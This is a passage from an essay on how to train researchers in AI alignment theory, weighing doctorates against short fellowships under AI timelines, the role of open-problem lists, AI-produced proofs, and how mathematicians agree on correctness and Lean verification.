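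People inside AI companies expect much faster change. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff and 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff but only 5% of American workers think AI could by then handle at least 80% of what they now do in their jobs. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August.

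The 91% is the share of people who hold this expectation, not the probability that it is correct, and each of them might think the outcome only slightly more likely than not. Even if AI can make one such discovery, human theorists might still have plenty to do. Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but people who expect AI to move fast are more likely to join an AI company, so it is hard to say how much weight to give their agreement.

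A third kind of forecast concerns the automation of AI research. Qureshi (2026) interviewed Benjamin Todd, cofounder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in May. Todd cited Anthropic's Jack Clark, who gives a 60% chance that AI research and development will be automated by the end of 2028. Forecasters Todd respects had given around a 10% chance that this would start during 2026. Todd sketches three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and does not think everyone should plan for the shortest. A senior official may have the most influence right now, whereas a new graduate has very little and has time to build some.

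Individual forecasts also change a lot. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that the forecasters it tracks mostly moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024 and to later ones in 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also reports slightly shorter timelines to an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Someone who began a doctorate in autumn 2023 would have seen forecasts move earlier, later and earlier again before starting the fourth year, and might have regretted leaving in response to the first change once the second came.

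### How much better must the graduate be?

A simple model shows how much the case for slow training depends on timelines. Suppose that research counts only until some deadline, such as the day AI systems become too powerful for new theory to help, and that every year of work before then is worth the same. Suppose also that the deadline arrives at a constant yearly rate *r*, so the chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Someone who starts work after *T* years can then expect e^(−*rT*)/*r* years of useful work.

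A fellow starts work after 0.25 years and a doctoral graduate after 5. The graduate can expect only e^(−4.75*r*) times as much working time as the fellow, so must be e^(4.75*r*) times as productive to match the fellow's expected output. The median deadline is 0.69/*r* years away, which gives the following figures.

| Median deadline | Chance that it comes before graduation | Productivity needed to break even |
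|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 82% | 5.2 times the fellow's |
| 5 years | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 10 years | 29% | 1.4 times |
| 24 years | 13% | 1.15 times |

Clark's estimate of 60% by the end of 2028, counted from the May interview, corresponds to a median of almost exactly two years. The 24-year row uses the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050. People in Sohl-Dickstein's San Francisco circle would call ten years a really long timeline, and at ten years the graduate has to be only 40% more productive.

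Nobody has measured how much more productive a doctorate makes a theorist. An advantage of 15% or 40% seems very likely if the training works at all. Doubling someone's output is plausible, given how much researchers differ. I would not plan on a fivefold gain, though someone who would otherwise never have learned to prove anything might see one. Even a large advantage at graduation may not make up for the years lost if the fellow finds good colleagues and catches up by year eight.

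Most people are unsure which row applies to them. If someone gives even odds to a two-year median and a 24-year median, and both the fellow and the graduate retire after forty years, the graduate has to be about 1.3 times as productive as the fellow to match the fellow's expected output. That is much closer to the bottom row than to the top. The fellow can expect only 2.6 years of useful work in the fast case and about 23 in the slow one, so most of the work either person can expect to do comes from the slow case.

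Someone who favors urgency could object that each year matters more in the fast case, because so few people will be ready. If a year in the fast case is worth ten in the slow case, the break-even figure rises to about 2.1. The objection is serious for engineers, whose work a company can use next month, but I find it weaker for theory. A theorem about trust usually needs years of further work before it affects how anybody builds an AI system, and in the fast case the fellow doesn't have those years either.

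### Doctorates that produce alignment research

The table assumes that students contribute nothing before they graduate. That is about right for a student whose thesis is on an unrelated part of mathematics. But a student who finds a willing supervisor can write the thesis on alignment. Alex Turner, for example, wrote his on AI systems that avoid seeking power.

Suppose an American student spends two years on courses and then does alignment research at half a fellow's rate until graduation. The break-even figure falls from 5.2 to 4.3 with a two-year median, and from 1.9 to 1.7 with a five-year median. The drop is small because much of the loss comes in the first two years.

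British students, who graduate in about three and a half years, do much better. If they too contribute at half a fellow's rate before graduating, starting when the fellow does, they need to be only twice as productive as the fellow afterward to break even with a two-year median, or 1.3 times as productive with a five-year median. A student who needs a master's degree first loses some of this advantage. Still, the shorter doctorate is worth considering seriously before a person with short timelines gives up on proper training.

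The admissions calendar, however, adds to the American student's delay. A December deadline falls more than eight months before a September start, while Iliad's October fellows had to apply by 31 August and could start about five weeks later. Adding the difference raises the two-year figure from 5.2 to about 6.4.

### Scarce mentors

The calculation so far assumes that the fellow starts useful work immediately. But few people can mentor in alignment theory, and a beginner who cannot find a mentor gains little from being available early. If a beginner is half as likely as a graduate to find a mentor, and nobody can do useful work without one, the break-even figure halves. With a five-year median, it falls from 1.9 to just under 1, so the doctorate is the better choice even if it makes the student no more productive.

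Mentors face a different choice because people who finished doctorates last year are applying now, so nobody has to wait five years for them. A mentor with one free place should take the applicant who will do the most with it, and short timelines are, if anything, a reason to prefer the trained one. This may be why Iliad asks for a doctorate despite being in a hurry. That requirement depends on earlier students having started doctorates despite the argument from urgency.

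A doctorate under an alignment theorist can take as much of a scarce mentor's time as twenty short fellowships. Doctoral students supervised by ordinary mathematicians use almost none of that time, but they learn less about which theorems would matter for alignment. A sensible compromise is for the student to have a mathematician as the main supervisor and talk to an alignment theorist once a month.

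### If governments slow AI down

Advocates of theory also have a reply that does not rely on any forecast. Regulation that slows AI down only gives people more time, and somebody has to use that time to find out how to align powerful systems. Slow theoretical work is an obvious way to use it, since it is the first thing people drop when they are in a hurry.

This argument supports theory more than it supports the doctorate. If governments could guarantee a three-year pause, after which the two-year median applied again, the graduate would still have to be 3.9 times as productive as the fellow, down from 5.2, because the fellow works through the pause too while the student spends most of it in training. A guaranteed ten-year pause would lower the figure to 1.6, but it would be risky for a student to count on one.

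### If AI does most of the theory

In August 2025, Sohl-Dickstein thought it quite likely that AI would solve open problems in theoretical mathematics within about six months. By November 2026, even Chu, who was defending the doctorate, took it as given that AI was solving age-old problems. A student who starts a mathematics doctorate now may spend five years learning to prove things that a model can prove by the time they finish.

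If AI takes over the theorist's whole job, that acts as an early deadline. For anyone who expects this in two years, the top row of the table applies, where starting quickly is better but neither person will achieve much. With a median of one year, the graduate would have to be 27 times as productive as the person who starts quickly to justify the slower training.

AI may instead take over the proofs and leave people to decide whether the definitions fit the question and which results are worth having. Trained judgment could then become much more valuable, since one person could direct work that used to need a group. Sohl-Dickstein expects something like this for a while, with the best few percent in enormous demand before demand drops to almost nothing. To benefit, a researcher would already need to be good when that period begins. Someone in the third year of a doctorate might be well placed,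 but someone starting in autumn 2027 could miss the period entirely.

This changes what a student should aim to get from a doctorate more than how many years it needs to take. If timelines are short, a doctorate spent mostly on proof technique looks like a poor choice, and considerably worse than one spent on choosing problems, criticising definitions and explaining why a correct theorem does not answer the question. But few mathematics departments would award a degree for those skills alone.

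## Where does a beginner's first problem come from?

A mathematics student seldom has to invent a first problem. In 1963 Rob Kirby, then a graduate student in Chicago, heard John Milnor present the seven most important open problems in topology, the study of shapes that stretch and bend. Six years later Kirby proved the last one for five or more dimensions. According to Quanta Magazine's *A New Agenda for Low-Dimensional Topology* (2024), he gives Milnor's list part of the credit because it offered more projects than the people around him in graduate school could have suggested.

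A student who inherits a problem like this gets several things along with the question:

- Somebody has stated it clearly enough that people will agree on what counts as a solution.
- Experts believe that it is open, so the student is unlikely to spend a year rediscovering an old theorem.
- People have a rough idea of how hard it is.
- A student who cannot solve all of it may still solve part.
- Somebody else wants to know the answer.

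These features help even when the student fails. If good mathematicians have tried a problem for thirty years, a failed attempt is weak evidence of the student's ability, and somebody will want to hear why the attempt didn't work.

### Two lists and a debate

Group theorists have kept a list of unsolved problems since 1965. A group is, roughly, a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. M. I. Kargapolov proposed publishing such a list during a conference in Kourovka, near Sverdlovsk, and a new issue has appeared every two to four years since. The online version of *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook*, edited by Khukhro and Mazurov (2014), reached its 21st issue in 2026 with 150 new problems. More than 500 people have contributed, and mathematicians have solved over three quarters of the problems in the first two issues.

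Problem 2.82 shows how well this can work for a beginner. The problem is whether equations that never use inverses can express a certain family of conditions on groups, one for each whole number *n*. The editors note that A. I. Shirshov dealt with *n* = 1, 2 and 3 in 1963, and G. Traustason with *n* = 4 in 1999. A student who reads this knows which papers to start with, where the last person stopped, and that *n* = 5 would be progress. The editors have removed a few problems that their authors came to think were ill-conceived.

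Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of questions about whole numbers and arrangements. He offered cash prizes for many of them, from a few dollars to several thousand, and the size of a prize roughly indicates how hard the question is. Many take only a sentence or two to state. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that a website run by Thomas Bloom still listed 652 of the questions as open in August 2026.

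Good problem lists take a lot of work from experienced people, even in topology, where researchers already agree on most definitions. Kirby published a list of about 80 problems in 1978 and another of 415 in 1997, and in 2023 topologists met in Pasadena for a week to make a third. Baykur, Kirby and Ruberman, in *K3*, describe how groups argued over each proposed problem until they agreed on whether to include it and how to state it, which often changed the question. A second participant then had to approve the final wording. The 37 official participants finished about 230 problems in five eight-hour days, or roughly six person-hours per problem, before any later editing. The published list has close to 400 problems and nearly a thousand smaller questions, according to *The Importance of a Problem List* (2026), from the American Institute of Mathematics, which hosted the workshop.

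They agree less firmly on what matters. Most of the problems on Kirby's earlier lists remained unsolved in 2023, but many had gone out of fashion. Still, a list shows a newcomer what people in the field currently care about. Arunima Ray's doctoral adviser gave her Kirby's second list for that reason soon after she passed her qualifying exams in 2011.

Philosophy has no list of open questions that the profession treats as important, as nescio13 points out in *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (Digressions and Impressions blog, 2026). Philosophy students mostly inherit debates instead, each with its positions and standard objections.

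One such debate is about what knowledge is. Many philosophers used to think that a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and they have good reason to believe it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with counterexamples. In a simpler case of the same kind, a person reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person's belief is true and they have good reason for it, but most people would say that the person does not know the time.

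One repair requires that the belief not depend on a false assumption, such as that the clock works. Alvin Goldman then described a driver who looks at a real barn in a district full of convincing fake ones. The driver does not seem to assume anything false, but many philosophers think the driver doesn't know that it is a barn, though others disagree. Timothy Williamson later argued that nobody can break knowledge down into simpler parts.

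A student entering the debate over how to define knowledge can propose a new definition and test it within hours against standard cases such as the stopped clock and the fake barns. If the definition fails, the student knows which case it failed on. A new counterexample counts as partial progress, and many people will want to read it. But nobody can say how hard the whole question is or what would settle it. The debate has still trained many philosophers, which suggests that a shared set of test cases can partly replace clearly stated problems.

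### Three agendas in alignment theory

For years the best-known public list of problems in alignment theory was the agent foundations agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that used to employ many people in the field. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote the first version in 2014. The agenda covers how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, and how it should decide when others can predict its choices. It also covers how an agent could trust a successor smarter than itself, and how to build an agent that lets people correct it. Demski's question about when one reasoner should trust another grew out of these problems.

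Another part of the agenda is how to reason about mathematics that one has not had time to work out. It seems sensible to give a probability of one in ten that the trillionth digit of pi is a 7 before computing it. But standard probability theory requires a perfect reasoner to be certain of every mathematical truth, so it cannot explain why one in ten is sensible. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed treating probabilities as prices in an imagined market for mathematical statements. They required that no trader with limited computing power could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, and they showed how to compute such prices.

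The result was probably the agenda's greatest success, but it would have been a bad first project. Nobody had agreed on what would count as a solution, so much of the achievement was working out what a solution should have to satisfy. A beginner could learn from the 2014 agenda that the problem existed and why it mattered, but got little help with starting on it.

Vanessa Kosoy, who runs a small research group called CORAL, has an agenda with many more places to start. It uses learning theory, the mathematics of how well a system can do after seeing limited data. Learning theorists often judge an agent by its regret, which is how much worse it does than an agent that knew from the start how the world worked. Many of their proofs assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly, which is impossible if the world is much bigger than the agent. Kosoy instead allows hypotheses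 that describe only part of the world. "It rains every Monday" leaves Tuesdays open, and an agent that believes it would plan for the worst Tuesday the hypothesis allows.

Kosoy mentored in the 2026 PIBBSS summer fellowship and required fellows to choose a project from a prepared list. In a typical project, the fellow took an existing idea from the agenda and explained it more fully or rigorously, perhaps with a few basic theorems. This is as close as any of these agendas comes to giving a student a problem from Kirby's list. But Kosoy also required applicants to have already proved non-trivial original theorems, so the list served people who had got their first problem elsewhere.

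The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on heuristic explanations, which are arguments that give good reason to expect something without proving it. For example, if we treat the digits of pi as random, we can expect about a tenth of the first trillion to be sevens. ARC wants such explanations for neural networks because proofs about large networks are usually out of reach and nobody can test a network on every input. Part of the work rests on a no-coincidence principle, which holds that if something extremely unlikely happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In 2025 ARC turned one version of the principle into a precise conjecture.

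| | MIRI's agenda | Kosoy's agenda | ARC's no-coincidence work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear statement | Seldom; mostly topics with examples | Often, for those who know the framework | One precise conjecture, surrounded by vaguer aims |
| Confidence that it is open | Low, since few agree on what would close a topic | High, if Kosoy is available to ask | Fairly high at first; needs checking as AI improves |
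| Rough difficulty | Little guidance | Kosoy chooses projects to suit fellows | Little guidance |
| Partial progress | Toy cases | Fuller explanations and basic theorems | Special kinds of circuit |
| Interest to someone else | A small group | Mostly Kosoy and collaborators | ARC and some complexity theorists |

These are rough judgements, but Kosoy's agenda does best. Its weakness is that it relies heavily on Kosoy to know which problems are open, which are too hard and which results would be worth having. A student can find much of this information in the Kourovka Notebook without knowing either editor. A problem from a list by 500 people is also more likely to interest somebody after the mentor moves on.

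### Ten weeks with ARC's conjecture

ARC's conjecture is about reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits through simple steps that can be undone. Suppose a circuit maps 3*n* bits to 3*n* bits. There are 2^(2*n*) inputs whose last *n* bits are all zero. If the circuit scrambles thoroughly, each of these inputs has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of giving an output that also ends in *n* zeros, so about 2^*n* of them should. With *n* = 10, that is about a thousand out of a million inputs, and the chance that no such input gives such an output is roughly 1 in 10^445.

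A circuit where none of them does must therefore be special in some way. The conjecture is that every such circuit has an explanation that a computer can check in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. To rule out empty explanations, the checker must also reject every explanation offered for 99% of random circuits.

A mentor should steer a beginner away from trying to refute this conjecture. If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find out whether any suitable input existed, and the conjecture would be true with no explanation needed. A refutation would therefore prove that P and NP are different, settling the most famous open problem in computer science.

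Special cases suit a beginner much better. A fellow could spend the first two weeks reading, checking whether anyone has settled the conjecture, and generating small examples. With *n* = 3 there are only 64 inputs to test, and about one in 10,000 random scramblings has the special property, so an ordinary laptop would soon find some.

Next, the fellow could restrict the circuit to two kinds of step, one that flips a bit and one that flips a bit if some other bit is 1. Each output bit then depends only on whether certain input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Linear algebra shows that if no input works, some group among the last *n* output bits contains an odd number of ones for all 2^(2*n*) inputs, so the bits in that group can never all be zero. Naming the group is the whole explanation, which takes *n* bits and can be checked quickly by a computer. A fellow with a mathematics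 degree could probably work this out by week five.

Then the fellow could add *k* steps that flip a bit only if two others are both 1. If the first of those two is 0, the step does nothing, and if it is 1, the step becomes one of the easy kind. Each such step therefore doubles the number of cases, so *k* of them produce 2^*k* easy problems. Ten steps give 1,024 cases, which a computer can handle, but forty give about a trillion, and a serious circuit has far more than forty. By week eight the fellow would have failed at a specific problem and learned that splitting into cases makes the explanation far too long.

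These results are small, and a specialist would find them easy. The special case is also misleading, because its explanation is a complete proof, whereas ARC expects to need explanations weaker than proofs. But a mentor could ask in week nine whether the special case resembled the real problem, and the fellow would have enough experience to give a sensible answer. The fellow would be practising research judgment on a question small enough to fit into the programme.

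A real project would probably be messier. MATS says one London stream in the theory track offers work on heuristic explanations, no-coincidence principles, and estimating quantities from how a system works instead of by random sampling. Fellows try a few problems and settle on one by the third week, and the mentor prefers people who can do productive research without a formal problem statement.

### The case against clear problems

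The AFFINE organisers would probably object to the ten-week plan, because they argue in their retrospective that researchers do not yet have good enough concepts of mind, values or goals to state the core problems of alignment. Most scientists work inside a frame, a shared set of concepts that determines which questions make sense and what counts as an answer. This is efficient in a settled science, but if the frame leaves out what makes a problem hard, people working inside it can make steady progress without ever reaching the hard part.

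The organisers think that newcomers can hardly avoid this. Most programmes expect results within months, and funders and colleagues reward legible work, meaning work whose achievements outsiders can easily see. In an unsettled field, the only predictable way to produce such work that quickly is to accept somebody's frame too early and solve problems inside it. Some newcomers who could have done foundational work therefore end up on easier and less important problems. Researchers keep improving existing formalisms but find new ones slowly, and much of the work concerns controlling weak or moderately strong systems, not aligning superintelligence. AFFINE concluded in a later funding request that the gaps in understanding "will not be filled by tackling the crisp, legible problems currently available."

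This is convincing as a description of the incentives. The extension decisions described earlier work this way, and even AFFINE's participants doubted at first that they were exempt from these incentives. The organisers eventually told them outright that they were there to work on ambitious theory, not problems they could make significant progress on in a month.

Mathematicians have similar complaints about a much more settled field. *Only Anatevka* (Sussman, 2026) argues that they call understanding their real goal but have set up incentives that reward something else. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, regrets the race to publish and that mathematicians let a foundation put prize money on a short list of problems. So an unsettled frame is not the only cause of such complaints. But a mathematician who chases a famous problem and may neglect deeper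 questions at least ends up with a theorem that others can use, whereas a theorem inside a bad frame for alignment may be useless.

The obvious reply is that beginners need a definite problem that they can fail to solve. A newcomer who spends a month thinking about whether the concept of an agent is confused may understand the problem better afterwards, or may only feel that they do, and it is hard for anyone to tell which. AFFINE's participants rated the seminar's effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10. That shows they valued the month, but people can feel that they understand a subject much better without being able to do anything new in it. The organisers admit that they cannot measure what they most wanted to achieve.

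People also tend to find a frame's flaws by working inside it. Philosophers lost confidence in the old definition of knowledge because repairs to it failed on specific cases. The fellow who gets a trillion cases from forty steps has a much better reason to be dissatisfied with ordinary proofs than one who heard in a lecture that they are too strict.

The reply works for a first problem but much less well for a fifth. Someone who is only given clear problems will get good at solving them but may never ask where they came from. AFFINE's organisers are right that few programmes leave room for that question. A reasonable order would be a serious, failed attempt at one clear problem, followed by a long period in which nobody asks for results. Fellowships usually provide the first part. AFFINE offered some of the second, but many of its participants had not yet had the first.

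### What AI has done to the lists

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an internal model, on 372 open problems. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired fourteen others. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly price that at $100 to $1,000.

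A large share of group theory's best-known open problems were solved in a day. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu described reading the group theory section and finding almost all the field's major open problems there. Henry Wilton wrote that open problems are a resource mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that they provide structure, long-term goals and a yardstick for progress. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people may no longer have enough reason to spend years getting good at mathematics.

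In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recounts that after the batch, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic settled the Riemann hypothesis working with internal Claude models. Just after Kirby's new list was published, Manolescu and Rozenblyum presented a solution to half of its Problem 5.16 in *Undecidability Problems for Semifree DG Algebras*. Google's AI had found two solutions almost entirely by itself. Manolescu had spoken at the workshop that produced the list.

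An inherited problem still gives a student a clear statement, but its other advantages have weakened. A problem that is open in September may be solved by March, so nobody can promise a student two years with it. How hard a problem has been in the past is also a poor guide to how hard it will be for a model. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty and tested five models on them, with a budget of $300 per model per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. That rate was much lower than in OpenAI's October batch, but the models, problems and budgets all differed, and a student would be unwise to assume the other 66 will stay open.

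Partial results may lose the most value. A student who settled the case *n* = 5 of Problem 2.82 would once have had a result that stayed respectable for decades. Now a model might settle every *n* the following week, making the student's result a special case before anyone had read it.

Beginners can now start by checking proofs produced by AI. The Kourovka editors mark problems for which an AI has proposed a solution that no mathematician has confirmed, and they invite anyone interested to confirm it or find a mistake in it. O. G. Kharlampovich, for instance, confirmed an AI solution to a problem from the 1960s. Checking such a proof is well defined, useful to somebody, and possible in a few weeks. However, it teaches little about choosing problems, and there will be less of it to do as more AI proofs are written in Lean.

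Lists of open problems that once gave students something to work on for three years now also supply tasks for AI agents. The website Left to Solve has 57,410 open problems, 1,939 of them already stated in Lean. Visitors assign a problem to their own AI agent, and a proof checker verifies the answer.

### Did the lists make mathematics an easy target?

On the Digressions and Impressions blog, nescio13 argues that mathematicians became "sitting ducks" by making their official problems legible. An agreed list of important problems helped them distribute honours, jobs and grants, and run much of their own affairs, but it also showed outsiders exactly what to solve. Individual newcomers needed years of training before they could compete, while a few companies with almost unlimited budgets faced only a fairly low technical hurdle.

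A follow-up, *On the future of the PhD and organizing intelligence* (nescio13, 2026), warns that the PhD itself may lose value. It suggests organising research so that it is less easy to read from outside, as the humanities do, as one option. It also considers the objection that mathematics may be a special case because of Lean, without which the proofs would have piled up while a small number of experts tried to check them.

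The objection seems stronger than nescio13 allows. Abolishing the official lists of problems would have given little protection, because companies could have collected open questions from ordinary papers, where mathematicians have always stated them. The companies needed problems whose answers a machine could check, both to find good proofs and to convince everyone else. If a philosopher published a list of the hundred most important questions about knowledge, no company could announce that it had solved 40% of them, because a machine couldn't check the answers.

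Hiding the problems would also hurt students more than companies. Kirby valued Milnor's list because it freed him from depending on the people nearby. Students without a public list can work only on what their supervisor happens to mention, and most fellows in alignment theory are roughly in that position now.

Agent foundations has so far had some protection from models because much of it is what Dovetail calls "pre-mathematical". A proof in Lean cannot settle whether a definition of trust captures what people care about. ARC's conjecture lacks this protection because it is precise enough for a model to attack. If a model resolved it, that would be good for alignment, where the point is to get the answer, but awkward for a fellow who was already working on it.

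### Are ill-posed problems now better training?

Ill-posed problems were always the better way to learn to choose and state a question, and that skill matters more as AI takes over the proofs. Nicholas Williams, in the same collection of reactions, points out that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are good. AFFINE's organisers expect models to keep improving fastest at research within a given framing, which would make progress depend on people who can find the right questions.

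Ill-posed problems are still worse first problems than clear ones, though. A beginner who gets nowhere with a vague question cannot tell whether the question was bad, the approach was bad, or five more weeks would have been enough. With a clear problem, the beginner can tell, even if an AI has already solved it. Students have long learned from exercises with answers at the back of the book. A problem that an AI has solved no longer leads to a paper or a mention in a reference letter, but alignment fellows lose less from this than doctoral students do, because most fellows were never going to get a professorship by solving such a problem.

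AI also makes a mixed approach possible. A fellow could take an ill-posed question, such as when one reasoner should trust another, write down one precise version of it, and have a model try to prove or refute that version. The fellow could then spend a day or two asking whether the answer was worth having. If each version takes half a week, the fellow could get through twenty in ten weeks, whereas earlier it seemed that a fellow would leave before learning how even one approach turned out.

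The fellow will learn from this only if somebody explains why version seven missed the point, and a model that is very good at proofs may be much worse at that. This would be a good use of the weekly hour with a mentor, especially as the mentor would no longer need to check the algebra. The fellow also needs to be able to follow the proofs. AFFINE's organisers warn that it is very hard to evaluate intellectual work you could not do yourself. So it would be sensible for the fellow to work out the first special case by hand, even though a model could do it in minutes. Someone who has found the odd number of ones in ARC's easy circuits for themselves is more likely to notice when a model has proved something slightly different from what they asked.

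## How does a field agree that a result is right?

Suppose a student has a proof that a cautious agent will trust a copy of itself. The supervisor might say that line twelve doesn't follow from line eleven. Or they might accept the proof but say the theorem isn't about trust, because the student's definition only requires the agent to predict the copy's next move. Or they might call the work poor whatever it proves, because it ignores an obvious counterexample and leaves its one good idea until page nine.

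The student learns something about research from each remark only if other competent people would say much the same. If half the field thinks line twelve is fine, the student has mostly learned what this supervisor likes. The remark about line twelve relies on agreement about correctness, the remark about trust on agreement about relevance, and the complaint about page nine on agreement about *quality*, meaning how good a piece of work is regardless of its conclusion.

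A student who is told that a step in a proof doesn't follow can confirm it the same evening by trying to derive the step from the previous line and failing. To accept that a definition is wrong, the student usually needs to see a case it misclassifies. The standard for quality takes longest to learn because nobody can write it down in full, so the student has to pick it up from many examples.

### Why mathematicians agree about proofs

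The usual explanation for why mathematicians agree about proofs is that an ordinary proof abbreviates a formal one, in which every line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. If two mathematicians disagree about a step, they can keep expanding it until one of them concedes. They almost never write out the whole formal version, and Weber (2015) points out in *Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice* that few published proofs come close to that standard. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* discusses Jeremy Avigad's argument that mathematicians have ways to keep informal proofs reliable anyway. An obvious one is to split a long argument into short lemmas that readers can check separately.

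Mathematicians also learn to see the same mistakes. In a 2012 experiment described in *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018), Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates as they judged arguments. All the mathematicians rejected the arguments that contained clear mistakes, and the undergraduates did so about half the time. The undergraduates looked more at formulas, while the mathematicians spent more time on whether each step followed from the one before. Some of the difference probably comes from selection, since people who can't spot errors rarely become mathematicians. The two groups did not differ significantly on arguments whose validity was debatable.

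Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found a similar pattern when they asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, more than 98% agreed about three of them, accepting two textbook-style proofs and rejecting an argument that relied only on examples. Weber's slides include a similar example-based argument from a student, who concluded that the square of every odd number is odd because the squares of 1, 3 and 5 are odd.

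The mathematicians split over the other two arguments. Only 62% accepted a proof that relied on a computer, and 39% accepted one that consisted of a picture. But they regarded both as unusual and knew that many colleagues might disagree with them. A student who writes ordinary proofs will seldom run into this disagreement.

### An elementary proof that divided mathematicians

Mathematicians can also disagree about an argument in basic calculus. The area under the curve *t*^*k* between 1 and *x* is (*x*^(*k*+1) − 1)/(*k* + 1), unless *k* is −1, when the formula divides zero by zero. In that case the area is the natural logarithm of *x*. One way to get this result is to let *k* approach −1. For *x* = 2, the formula gives 0.6956 when *k* is −0.99 and 0.6934 when *k* is −0.999, and the logarithm of 2 is 0.6931.

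This method assumes that if a series of curves approaches a final curve, the areas under them approach the area under it, which isn't always true. A spike of height *n* and width 1/*n*, just to the right of zero, has area 1 for every *n*. But as *n* grows, the height at any fixed point eventually drops to zero and stays there, so the final curve has no area. This doesn't happen with the curves *t*^*k*, but a careful author would explain why.

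Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, showed 109 research mathematicians an argument for the logarithm formula that swapped the limit and the area without justifying the swap. They said it had been submitted to the *Mathematical Gazette*, a journal of expository articles. Twenty-nine (27%) judged the argument valid and the other 80 judged it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians.

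The researchers then told all the participants that a mathematician had criticised the swap. Over 80% found the criticism reasonable, both among those who had accepted the argument and among those who had rejected it. But 83% of those who had accepted the argument (24 of 29) said the criticism was not enough to make it invalid, compared with 24% of those who had rejected it. Most participants could see the gap once someone pointed it out but disagreed about whether an author may leave it, so carelessness explains little of the split.

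Inglis and colleagues concluded that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. In *Mathematical proof*, Giaquinto (2016) argued that the data do not support the striking conclusion that there is probably no objective standard of proof. The study seems to show something narrower, because everybody knew that the formula was true, and anyone who wanted the missing justification could have written it in a line or two. The acceptable size of a gap also depends on the reader, and the participants may have imagined different readers of the *Gazette*.

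This sort of disagreement does a student little harm. If one professor would accept the swap and another would not, the student can add the line and satisfy both. The student may also have little choice. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) observes that a novice will often not argue hard about a proof with someone higher in the hierarchy.

Mathematicians can settle almost all disputes about a proof by writing out more of its steps. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) examines several famous disputes and finds most of them shallow. Shing-Tung Yau, for example, said that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture had substantial gaps, but he accepted the strategy and thought that others had since filled the gaps, so the dispute was about credit. A harder case is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, released in 2012. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix said in 2018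 that one crucial step did not work, Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood it, and neither side persuaded the other.

### What a check in Lean settles

Lean would have ended the argument about the logarithm formula by rejecting the swap until somebody justified it. It applies the same standard to pure and applied mathematicians. A Lean proof also differs from the kind of computer proof that divided mathematicians in the surveys. Weber gives the example of a formula for pi whose published proof was a single command to Mathematica, a commercial algebra program. Readers had to trust the program and could not see the steps, whereas a Lean proof contains all its steps, and a small, well-understood piece of software checks them.

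How mathematicians check proofs matters more now that AI writes many of them. They do not check every argument line by line, and *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes their reliance on a sense of "smell". This has worked fairly well because people with poor mathematical intuition tend to make superficial mistakes as well as deep ones, which puts a reader on guard. A model that writes fluently could get a wrong step past that reader. Koberda (2026), in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, notes that almost anyone can get an AI to produce a subtly wrong argument, but finding the fault may take years of training. If the proof is in Lean, a first-year student can tell that something is wrong, though perhaps not what.

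Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The statement that (*n* − 1) + 1 = *n* for every natural number *n* is therefore false, because it fails when *n* is 0. A misstated theorem can also be provable. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a theorem about trustworthy agents could pass every check because no agent could satisfy its definition of trustworthy.

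Koberda adds that a formal check doesn't explain why an argument works or what its result means. Mathematicians learn to judge these things, and to tell a natural generalisation from an artificial one, through something like an apprenticeship. With Lean, a learner in any mathematical field can get nearly complete agreement that a result is correct without needing a supervisor. This helps an alignment fellow as much as a doctoral student, but both depend more on other people to judge relevance and quality than to judge correctness.

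### Whether mathematicians agree about which proofs are good

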